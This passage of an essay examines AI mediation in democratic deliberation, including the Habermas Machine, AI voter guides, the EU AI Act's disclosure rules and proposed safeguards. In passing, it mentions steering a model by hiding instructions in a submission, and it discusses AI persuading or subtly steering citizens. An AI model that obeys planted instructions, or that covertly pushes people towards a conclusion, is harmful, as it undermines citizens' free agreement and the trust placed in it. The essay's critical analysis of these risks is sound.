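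155 readers from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less like the writer's personal opinion. There was no detectable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critique round helped. In the main experiments, with 1,692 participants, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which some revisions used the members' critiques and others ignored them. Members ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

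Groups also ended up less divided. The researchers subtracted the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a 4 to 1 split scores 60 and a 3 to 2 split scores 20. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority adds 40 points in a five-person group, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

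Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their groups became no less divided. The statements therefore had an effect that reading opinions alone did not. This result doesn't show how the machine compares with conversation, because participants couldn't reply to one another.

To see how the machine treated minorities, the researchers used software that represents a text's meaning as numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". In divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of the members. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their share, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. The measure is rough, since it explains only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions. Although the revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their share,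 members more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

Lastly, the researchers recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. In spring 2023 these people discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions of an hour, without the expert witnesses that a citizens' assembly would normally hear. Their opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine:

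| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, which could be chance.

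### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argued that three democratic goals are hard to achieve together: political equality, in which everyone's voice counts the same; participation by as many people as possible; and deliberation, in which people think the issue through. Each familiar democratic format gives up at least one of them.

| Format | Equality | Participation | Deliberation |
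|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Open online forum | No, since organised interests can dominate | Yes | Sometimes |
| Deliberative poll (a random sample meets to discuss, then votes) | Yes | No | Yes |

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that AI mediation could ease the trilemma. Most of them work at Google DeepMind and several built the Habermas Machine, so they are arguing for their own work, though they are fairly open about what they don't know.

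Their case is clearest on participation. A person can reconcile five opinions but not a thousand. They propose seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, then among the ten clusters, writing 111 statements in all. Each resident might spend 15 minutes taking part. Residents could also check their own table's statement and would notice an opinion the machine had made up, which would be hard to spot in a single summary of 1,000 residents' paragraphs.

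However, the experiments used groups of no more than five, and Tessler and colleagues warn that larger groups may get short, bland statements. Combining opinions in layers can also distort them. If each group sided with its majority, 216 of the town's 1,000 residents could decide the outcome, with six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes this very unlikely, and real statements are compromises, but whoever assigned the seats would have some power over the result.

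The simulated election gives everyone an equal vote, though organisers could change the voting rule if they wanted minorities to count for more. Because the rule uses rankings, nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. The shop worker who shakes when he speaks would write in private, and his vote would count as much as Miriam's, but only if the model predicts his ranking as accurately as hers. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write non-standard English. They suggest letting members see and correct their predicted rankings, which would have caught the mistake about the woman who drives her father.

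The case is weakest on deliberation. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if all five members believe a false accident figure, the statement may repeat it. Tessler and colleagues propose adding an AI that answers members' questions before they write, or coaches them in expressing their views. They also warn that a coach that builds rapport could manipulate people. Either addition would bring back an AI interlocutor, along with the doubts about whether its listeners agree freely.

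The machine increases participation and equality by requiring less of each person. It is closer to a referendum in which voters help write the question than to a deliberative poll. That may still be an improvement on an ordinary referendum, in which officials write the question.

Others have since applied the idea in new settings. Tessler and colleagues cite early but promising results from a similar 2025 tool that writes fact-checking notes for the social network X. Habermolt and the single AI that wrote budgets in Anthis and colleagues' study do similar work. The 2024 results come from Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. A mediator built on a current model would probably write better, but specialised training mattered more than size in the 2024 tests, where the trained Chinchilla beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was only given instructions for the task.

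### Endorsing a statement and understanding one another

The machine might offer the assembly this sentence: "The town should cut traffic in the centre while protecting access for everyone who needs it." Miriam, Tomasz and the woman who drives her father could all endorse it without learning anything about one another, because Miriam would be thinking of buses and wheelchairs, and Tomasz of his van at two in the morning.

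Palomo Hernández objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that members of a Habermas Machine group act only four times, twice to write and twice to judge, and always alone, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. He thinks the designers also misread Habermas, who said that speakers in communicative action must be open to reaching agreement but never required them to reach it, and who called full consensus unattainable. The Habermas Machine fails if it doesn't produce an agreed statement, whereas a good deliberation can end with people knowing exactly why they disagree.

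Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" requires less than shared belief. It covers whatever people will accept as a starting point for further discussion, which could take the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y". This is a fair answer about what the machine could write. Everyone might endorse an accurate account of their disagreement, and Gutmann and Thompson, who expect moral disagreement to last, would welcome one. In the 2024 experiments, though, the drafting model learned from statements that people had rated highly, and vague sentences can earn high ratings. Outside readers did find its statements more informative than the human mediators', which suggests that members didn't prefer them for being vague. But the main measures covered how strongly members endorsed a statement, not what they thought it committed them to. Asking each member separately whether the statement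 would let a locksmith drive in at night would test that.

Some of Palomo Hernández's other charges are weaker. He calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because it picks the statement with the highest average predicted approval, but that describes a 2022 predecessor, and the 2024 version compares rankings. He objects that a language model wrote the discussion questions and that the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, but he grants that a group could bring its own questions. He also says that the machine's final statement is closed to further debate, but nothing in the procedure stops members from reopening the matter, and Tessler and colleagues describe the outputs as proposals for people to refine or reject.

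Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects to keeping participants apart. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he imagines people sitting in separate pods and making policy through the machine, and denies that this is deliberation. He thinks people come to understand one another's values through disagreement and emotion, which the machine filters out. He also points out that the 2024 study didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more.

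Tessler and colleagues accept that caucus mediation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. But they see its privacy as a benefit, because people may be franker when nobody can judge them. They also argue that a small meeting does nothing for the many people who are affected by its decision but aren't in the room. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome, often said that they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt pressed to adopt one. These answers matter, but participants can feel that they have learned about other people's views without having had to respond to them.

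Sætra's objection is weaker against AI that helps people talk to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (Hadfi and colleagues, 2023) studied software agents that joined the discussion. Tessler and colleagues also report a 2023 study of Stanford's online deliberation platform, in which participants rated AI-moderated discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones. Such a moderator might give the shop worker his turn to speak and let him decide what to say.

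### Groups that last

Palomo Hernández also notes that the machine leaves out parties, unions and associations, which normally connect a small discussion to the wider public. Suppose the machine works perfectly and all 130 members endorse closure with exemptions. When they go home, no organisation has promised to defend the plan if shopkeepers protest, and the members have no particular reason to compromise with each other next year. In ordinary politics, people often accept a bad deal because they expect to need the other side later.

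One such group is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition whose members include churches, Islamic centres, rural organisers, childcare workers and Black barbershops. The US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion outraged the coalition's progressive Christians and pleased its Muslim groups and some others. By its former director's account, leaders who had been meeting every month worked through the dispute and stayed together, and the coalition went on to help pass a large package of social legislation in 2023. An agreed paragraph about abortion could hardly have achieved that. This is one success, and plenty of coalitions that meet regularly fall apart.

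Tessler and colleagues open their case with the formula that American doctors, patients and advocates negotiated for ranking people waiting for kidney transplants. It has ten variables, and patients and practitioners widely praised it. Tessler and colleagues say that "the only serious limitation" was that it took 20 years. A faster process might have saved lives. But people who began with very different ideas of fairness may have needed some of that time to learn to bargain with each other, and if a mediator had produced the formula in an afternoon, half of them might have been unwilling to accept it.

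This is a reason not to replace organised groups with AI mediation, but groups could still use a mediator themselves. Tessler and colleagues suggest that neighbourhood associations, school boards and parties drafting a platform might do so. A tenants' group could use the mediator to word its demands and its meetings to decide what to do about them, and it would lose something only if members stopped coming to the meetings.

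### Who controls the wording

Any group that lets someone else draft its text gives the drafter some power, because several different texts may be about equally acceptable. Suppose members would equally endorse "emergency trades may enter" and "the council may license emergency trades to enter". The first wording lets a tradesperson drive in when a customer calls, while the second lets the council refuse. If the AI mediator shows only the second, members will rate it highly without knowing there was an alternative. High endorsement therefore can't show that the mediator didn't influence the outcome. A better writer has more of this power because it can find more texts that people will accept.

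The 2024 experiments ease this worry somewhat. On a scale from "disagree" to "agree", 96% of the machine's group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that part of the effect comes from having a mediator at all. In Argyle and colleagues' experiment, help with wording did not change people's policy positions.

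Tessler and colleagues also tested for bias directly, by checking whether the groups in the virtual assembly whose statements leaned towards "agree" were also the groups that moved towards agreeing. They found no statistically significant link, but the estimate was positive (0.11, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.03 to 0.25), so the test can't rule out a modest effect. The test also compares groups with each other, so it would miss a slant that the machine gave to every group alike. If all the statements on asylum had used the same sympathetic vocabulary, for example, every group might have moved the same way without the test detecting it.

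Support for easier asylum rules rose from a minority of 39% to a majority of 51%. Tessler and colleagues take this shared shift as a sign that deliberation helped people find a common view. They may be right, but every group in the assembly used the AI mediator, so we can't tell how the same people's views would have changed if they had talked among themselves without it.

Sætra adds that people may look less carefully for slant when a machine does the writing. If Miriam drafted the assembly's resolution, her opponents would check every clause for traps. The outside readers thought the machine's statements sounded less like one person's opinion than the human mediators' did, and people are less suspicious of such text whether or not it is less slanted. The risk that slant goes unnoticed grows as more assemblies use the same system.

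Members could resist a statement by criticising it, ranking it last or saying that they disagreed with it. But one of the machine's statements always won, and members couldn't put their own on the ballot. To that extent the machine decided for them, and it would decide less if members could enter their own drafts or vote to issue no statement.

### The AI penalty

A mediator can't represent people who stay away because of it, however fairly it treats those who take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested whether AI deters people from taking part, using a preregistered survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany and quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six of twelve tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as choosing topics, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating.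 Three of the six, chosen at random, were assigned to an AI and the rest to a human. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and answered five questions about how good the deliberation would be.

Respondents' interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task, and their quality rating was 0.29 points lower. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It is small, about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality, but it was most visible in the work an AI mediator does, such as summarising, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions. Respondents rated AI about as highly as people for fact-checking, where Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think AI is less reliable.

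The penalty also varied widely between people. By the study's estimates, it was about 0.47 points of interest for a respondent one standard deviation more worried than average about the risks of AI, and about 0.13 for a respondent one standard deviation less worried. People who saw large benefits in AI, or who thought that it could have a personality or a sense of morals, showed little or no penalty. Whoever ran the deliberation, income and education made no clear difference to people's interest in taking part, but interest in politics and enjoyment of hard thinking did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that AI could add a new divide between people who are comfortable with AI and people who aren't, on top of the existing ones.

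The respondents, surveyed in one country in February 2025, were only imagining a deliberation, and stated interest is a poor guide to who will take part. People who used the Habermas Machine mostly liked it, so experience may reduce the penalty. But people decide whether to join before they have that experience, and those who liked the machine had already agreed to take part in a study.

Mini-publics usually replace people who decline with others of the same age, class or region. If a 60-year-old who distrusts AI declines and an enthusiastic one takes her place, the assembly still loses a sceptic. The loss would be worst in an assembly about AI itself, such as one on whether the police should use it, because an AI mediator would put off many of the people with the strongest objections. The sample in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly matched the UK population on five characteristics,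 which did not include attitude to AI.

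## Under what conditions could citizens legitimately deliberate with an AI?

In the closure decision, the council could use a language model to summarise residents' letters, predict how absent residents would vote or write the resolution. Alternatively, people could do all of that themselves while residents consult a chatbot at home. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would treat these uses differently, because they recommend keeping language models out of the formal public sphere and using them to strengthen the informal one.

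The formal public sphere is where people with official standing debate and take decisions, as in a parliament, a council vote or a referendum. The informal public sphere is the unstructured talk in which members of a political community look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account. Lazar and Manuali concede that there is no sharp boundary between the two, but they ask developers who have a choice to favour the informal sphere.

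Their strongest argument is that citizens with opposed interests can live together under a procedure only if the losers have reason to accept its results. A majority vote gives them that reason, because anybody can understand it and check the count. If a language model works out the result from everyone's statements, a second run might produce a different result, and nobody can show the losers how the model reached the first one. Somebody might also have steered the model by hiding instructions in a submission.

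Lazar and Manuali also think that citizens who let a model deliberate for them lose the chance to change one another's views. They distrust the encouraging experiments because the participants calmly discussed questions that mostly didn't affect them. Under those conditions, they argue, almost any way of making decisions would look good, including ordinary representative democracy.

The one formal use they leave open is summarising responses to public consultations, once researchers know how to test the summaries properly. They would hold a model to a higher standard than a civil servant, because a civil servant can answer for her mistakes and reads a limited number of letters, while a model's slant could affect every consultation in the country. Models also tend to miss rare points, which may come from the few people a policy would seriously harm.

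The line protects the counting of votes better than it protects the forming of opinions. If Manin is right that legitimacy comes from how people form their will, much of what makes a decision legitimate happens on the informal side, where Lazar and Manuali welcome AI. They mention its success in arguing people out of conspiracy theories as a benefit, but an AI can also argue people into them, so we still need to decide how AI should behave where it is allowed.

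### A chatbot before a referendum

A referendum is part of the formal sphere, but voters read up on it in the informal one. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot for this purpose on three measures from California's November 2024 ballot, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug offences. They randomly assigned 1,463 voters to use either the online version of the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that used the same guide to answer questions.

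The chatbot group scored 18% better on questions whose answers were deep in the guide and took 10% less time to answer them, but did no better on basic questions. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. When asked to look up something that mattered to their vote, they spent 80% longer on it. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or vote choice, though their estimates for vote choice were imprecise.

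This is about the easiest case for Lazar and Manuali's position, because the chatbot used one official source, took no side and left the voting to citizens. It may also have helped equality a little, since it made finding information feel easier for people who knew little beforehand, though only when the researchers told them how well they had done with the chatbot.

*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports another preregistered experiment, in which 2,474 voters in California and Texas rated a similar chatbot as trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. Trust is a weaker reason to use such a chatbot than accuracy, because people often don't notice when an AI's claims are false.

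Voters often consult general-purpose chatbots, and sometimes ask them whom to vote for. Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* (2026) reports that nearly 5% of British voters had already used one to decide how to vote before the local elections in May 2026, and that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so in 2025. The Dutch data protection authority warned against using chatbots this way after finding that popular ones recommended two of the 15 parties far too often. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD researchers asked chatbots general questions in English about the American elections and found that 12% of the answers could have meaningfully misled a voter. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for election day.

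Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far, because websites that match voters to parties mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, while chatbots could reach others. She would rather have independent auditors test the advice.

Lazar and Manuali's criterion allows chatbots that explain a ballot measure, recommend a party or argue for a side, because none of them makes the decision. But a voter who accepts a party recommendation without understanding the reasons defers in much the way Lafont objects to, even though she fills in the ballot herself.

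### Four principles

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, accept the line and propose four principles for AI that supports deliberation:

- *Agency.* AI should help citizens reflect and choose, without manipulating them or pressing them towards a conclusion.
- *Respect.* It should help people who disagree to treat each other civilly, without suppressing the disagreement.
- *Equality.* Everyone should have an equal opportunity to contribute and be heard, and no person, bot or group should dominate.
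- *Augmentation.* AI may help citizens find information, express themselves and understand others, but may not do the work of citizenship for them.

They consider these four conditions necessary and sufficient. They leave out transparency because a system could be completely open about how it works and still manipulate people. They reject user satisfaction as a guide because people often prefer agreement to a good challenge. In experiments they cite, flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and people saw those chatbots as unbiased.

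The principle of agency is hard to apply. Enríquez and his colleagues want AI to improve how citizens reason without influencing what they conclude, but giving Tomasz the accident figures may do both. If the principle prohibited every influence on a conclusion, BallotBot would violate it whenever a fact it provided changed somebody's vote. A more workable version would allow an AI to change people's conclusions by informing them, but not to aim at a particular conclusion. The AI that the council told to argue for closure would fail that test, however honest it was.

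The four principles also leave out part of reciprocity. The principle of respect covers how citizens treat each other, but none of the four requires anyone to answer to Tomasz for what the AI tells him. So it makes sense to check each proposed safeguard separately against each of equality, reciprocity and free agreement.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI by the time of the first interaction, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Is It A Bot?* The only exception is where this would be obvious to a reasonably alert person, and the European Commission interprets that exception narrowly. An AI agent that acts for someone else must also identify that person or organisation.

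Mondaq's *Using AI In Your Business?* explains that, under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a chatbot has to identify itself as AI in its opening message. Calling it "your assistant" or mentioning it in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and long conversations need reminders. The EU postponed other parts of the Act, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that it left the substance of these duties unchanged. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppliers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial in a way software can recognise. That deadline has passed, so the Article 50 duties apply to both old and new systems.

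Free agreement requires that people not be deceived, and the duty to identify a chatbot removes one kind of deceit. Naming the organisation behind an agent also gives Tomasz someone to complain to, which makes the exchange slightly more reciprocal. But the duty covers only what the speaker is and whom it acts for, so a chatbot could comply without telling him that the council had instructed it to win him over.

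Labelling an AI as an AI probably doesn't make it much less persuasive, although the evidence is indirect. Warnings made no noticeable difference in the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Tomaino's findings suggest that an honest label could even slightly increase an AI's influence, because people argue back less against a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey suggests that a label might also put off people who distrust AI. The case for labels rests on consent, because people can't agree to argue with an AI if they don't know that it is one.

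### Speaking more slowly and briefly

Limits on the AI's speed and message length have the best evidence, since they removed its entire lead over coached debaters. But they would leave it well ahead of an average member, and it could still talk to all 130 members at once, every evening. Organisers would also have to cap its total time with each member.

Enríquez and colleagues describe two platforms, Pol.is and deliberation.io, that already limit how many contributions each user can make.

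But members may also lose information they wanted. The council could avoid this by limiting what the AI volunteers while letting it answer at length when a member asks. Tomasz would then control how much he hears. These limits would not make the AI more open to his reasons or more accountable for the reasons it gives.

### Arguing both sides

Having one AI argue both for and against closure would be as fair to the two sides, and as informative for Tomasz, as giving each side an equally good AI.

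*AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system for questioning proposed laws on AI. One mode presents several perspectives on a bill. Participants found that it raised issues they would have needed much longer to find themselves. But one said that working without the perspectives "allowed me as a human to think a little bit more", and another worried that the perspectives sorted issues into "buckets" and restricted thinking. These are a few people's impressions, so they don't show which mode led to better judgements.

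Before an AI can present both sides of a question, somebody has to decide what the sides are. If it argues only for and against closure, both cases may leave out the option of exempting emergency trades. Balance can also mislead, because giving equal time to both sides of a false conspiracy theory would make the theory look more credible than it is. On a question about values, nobody has a neutral measure of whether the two cases are equally strong.

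### Asking questions instead

An AI could take no side and only ask citizens what they think and why. Enríquez and colleagues describe Enríquez's 2025 experiment, in which an AI asked people to set out arguments for their own view and gave them no new information. Fewer participants held extreme positions afterwards, and participants felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. Enríquez attributes the change to seeing other perspectives rather than to finding better arguments.

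The result is encouraging for free agreement, because the reasons people end up with are their own. But a tool that reliably moves people towards the middle is still moving them in a particular direction, and the middle isn't always right, as in 1750, when wanting to abolish slavery immediately was an extreme view.

Questions can steer people too. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), on AI in urban planning, warns that an agent built to encourage reflection may introduce framing effects of its own. Tomasz may begin thinking about the issue differently depending on whether the AI first asks him who would enjoy a quieter street or who would be locked out at night. The developer Shutaro Aoyama found this problem in his own work on Cartographer, a Japanese tool that helps assembly members sort out their thoughts before they talk to each other. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues,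 2026) quotes his name for the danger, "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning that the system composes a view for someone and hands it back as if it were theirs.

*CivicChats*, a tool for American voters from researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University, combines several of these approaches. A voter picks a ballot measure and one of three modes:

1. *Q&A* explains what the measure does and the main considerations, without favouring a side.
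2. *Argumentative* gives strong arguments against whatever position the voter holds.
3. *Reflective* asks which values lie behind the voter's reaction, and what it would take to change their mind.

Voters can record their position as yes, no or undecided and change it at any time. The developers tried to keep replies short enough for a comfortable conversation, and use a separate model to check whether the chatbot is even-handed, pushes back and avoids leading language.

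The argumentative mode can affect the result of a vote, even though challenging everybody seems fair. Suppose it changed the minds of four in ten users, whichever side they started on. A measure with 80% support among these users would lose 32 points and gain 8, leaving it with 56%. If the mode changed half of all minds, every measure would finish at 50%, whatever its merits. The real effect is probably much smaller, since voters choose the mode and can leave it. A better case should also keep more of its supporters than a worse one.

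The team's preregistered study compares the three modes with ways of learning about a measure without a chatbot. It tests how well voters understand the measure, how confident they are and how well they justify their position, then checks again after a month. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes the study as under way and looking for participants. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, so the evidence so far covers how CivicChats behaves but not how it affects voters.

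### Admitting uncertainty

In *Designing with Uncertainty*, Delacroix suggests that chatbots could give people somewhere to try out half-formed thoughts before defending them in public. She says that unions, churches and civic associations once provided such places, and that social media rewards people for sounding certain. A chatbot could help by being open about its own uncertainty.

She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing information, such as how many shoppers arrive by car, which a survey could settle. *Hermeneutic* uncertainty remains even when everyone has the same information, because people can reasonably interpret a situation in different ways. The woman who drives her father to the pharmacy and the planner who counts bus stops may agree on every fact and still mean different things by "access". If a chatbot said it was 70% confident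 that closure would preserve access, it would obscure their disagreement about what the word means.

Delacroix's main proposal is an interface that shows answers from several models trained on different data, without combining them. Members would see one model describe closure as a matter of children's safety and another as a matter of getting to work. This would make it harder for one supplier's vocabulary to pass as neutral. In the American midterms, a voter who saw Grok's and GPT's choices side by side would at least have known that they rarely agreed.

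The proposal has not yet been tested in an experiment like the one on BallotBot. A modest tone could also earn an AI undeserved trust, since people may argue less with a speaker who keeps admitting doubt. Tomasz would also still be choosing among models that have no obligations to him.

### Rules that citizens can inspect and change

If the council published the AI's instructions, members could see whether the council had told the AI to favour closure. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) goes further and proposes publishing the rules for choosing which arguments voters see. In its example, a city asks residents whether to extend its night buses. Residents have submitted five arguments in favour and four against, and the ballot has room for two from each side. Each side's arguments draw on five kinds of reason, such as safety or cost. Picking arguments at random would show a voter about 2.4 of the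 five kinds on average.

Suppose the city's rule were to show voters the two arguments with the most endorsements. They would see three of the five reasons on each side, but not the argument that the new rosters would breach the staff's rest agreement, because only two people have endorsed it. A driver could notice this, explain why it matters and ask the city to change the rule. That would be much harder if a language model picked the arguments, because nobody could tell her what rule it had followed.

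Publishing the instructions doesn't reveal a slant that comes from a model's training, and the supplier could still change the model. Aoyama similarly says of his own tool that transparency deals with intentional bias but not with how wording and question order shape thought. Testing what a system does can catch more, and the Dutch authority found the skewed voting advice this way.

Inspection is more useful when members can act on what they find. Delacroix wants communities to be able to experiment with their chatbot's settings and decide on them together, which she calls tinkerability. This answers part of Monti's objection that chatbots can't revise their own norms. If Tomasz shows the assembly that the AI keeps treating night-time call-outs as work that people could schedule, the AI still won't be open to his reasons, but the members, who are responsible for it, can consider them and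 vote to correct its instructions.

### Talking it over and voting

Members could also discuss what the AI told them with their neighbours, who can be moved by reasons and have to live with the result. This safeguard helps reciprocity more than any of the others. Lazar and Manuali suspect that much of the value of such discussion depends on meeting in person, where people feel accountable to each other. Enríquez and colleagues agree that meeting in person is the gold standard, but think well-designed online discussion can achieve comparable results for people who would otherwise miss out.

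Discussion doesn't necessarily remove an AI's influence, though. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that talking first with an opinionated chatbot affected both participants' own views and the outcome of later online discussions between people. If all 130 members have spent an evening with the same AI, they may all raise the same 17 points. The council could ask members to talk to each other and write down their views before using the AI, so they can compare those views with what it tells them.

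The members then vote. People rather than models should do this, for the reason Lazar and Manuali give about losers, and one person, one vote keeps the members formally equal. But voting does not undo persuasion that happened beforehand. In the earlier example, the AI won by 78 to 52 even though only humans voted. Members also need to control what is on the ballot, as the Habermas Machine showed.

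| Safeguard | Equality | Reciprocity | Free agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is an AI | Doesn't help | Identifies someone who could answer for it | Removes one kind of deceit |
| Speaking slowly and briefly | Removes much of its advantage | Doesn't help | Gives more room to object |
| Arguing both sides | Repairs inequality between the sides | Doesn't help | Supplies missing reasons, if the sides are well chosen |
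| Only asking questions | Helps, since it adds no arguments | Matters less, since it makes few claims | Helps, but questions can steer |
| Admitting uncertainty | Weakens any single supplier's influence | Doesn't help | Shows what remains open |
| Rules members can inspect and change | Checks the organisers and, partly, the supplier | Lets members' reasons change the rules | Exposes crude steering |
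| Discussion with other people | Uncertain if everyone used the same AI | Restores it between citizens | Helps, but the AI's influence may persist |
| A human vote | Gives everyone one vote | Doesn't help | Comes after the persuasion |

### What happens to citizens over time

All these safeguards concern a single decision. Chwalisz and colleagues, most of whom work with DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, worry about how people's ability to deliberate changes over many decisions. They compare it to a set of seven muscles that weaken without exercise: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. By vulnerability they mean the willingness to share feelings, put up with conflict and feel the weight of other people's experiences.

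One test comes from the scientist David Krakauer, who asks what happens when people lose access to a tool. People who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so he calls the abacus a complementary tool. A tool is competitive if people's own ability declines once they rely on it. An AI that translates between citizens leaves them to do the deliberating, but one that writes a citizen's speech or weighs up the evidence for them takes over what they were there to practise.

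Sorting a group's ideas into themes is a harder case. A model can do this slow work in seconds, but facilitators told DemocracyNext that the group loses energy when an AI takes over, and one called the sorting "the heart of the process". At a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, which worked in seven languages, organisers instead used AI to give each member a summary of the day in their own language. A facilitator checked the summaries first, and members could use them as a starting point for further work.

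The evidence that AI weakens these abilities is still thin. Chwalisz and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which even ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading made people perform worse once the help was gone. They admit that researchers haven't tested most deliberative tools this way, so their paper often has to infer a tool's effects from how it works.

BallotBot comes close to such a test. A week after the first survey, Ash and colleagues quizzed voters again without the chatbot or the guide, and the two groups scored the same. An AI judge also found no difference in the quality of the reasons they gave for their votes. The chatbot had produced no lasting gain in knowledge, but no detectable harm either. Among people who kept using the tools that week, those who used the chatbot more scored higher on the quiz, and those who used the guide more wrote better reasons. People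 chose how much to use each tool, so this doesn't show that either one caused the difference.

A week with one chatbot is also weak evidence about the effects of relying on one for years, and those effects should be compared with what people would otherwise do. Many citizens rarely have to defend a political view to anyone who disagrees, so a chatbot that pushes back may give them more practice than they get now. A chess player can improve by losing to a program every evening, provided she chooses her own moves. A council could test whether its AI improves members' own ability to argue by asking them to debate the next question without it, alongside residents who had never used it.
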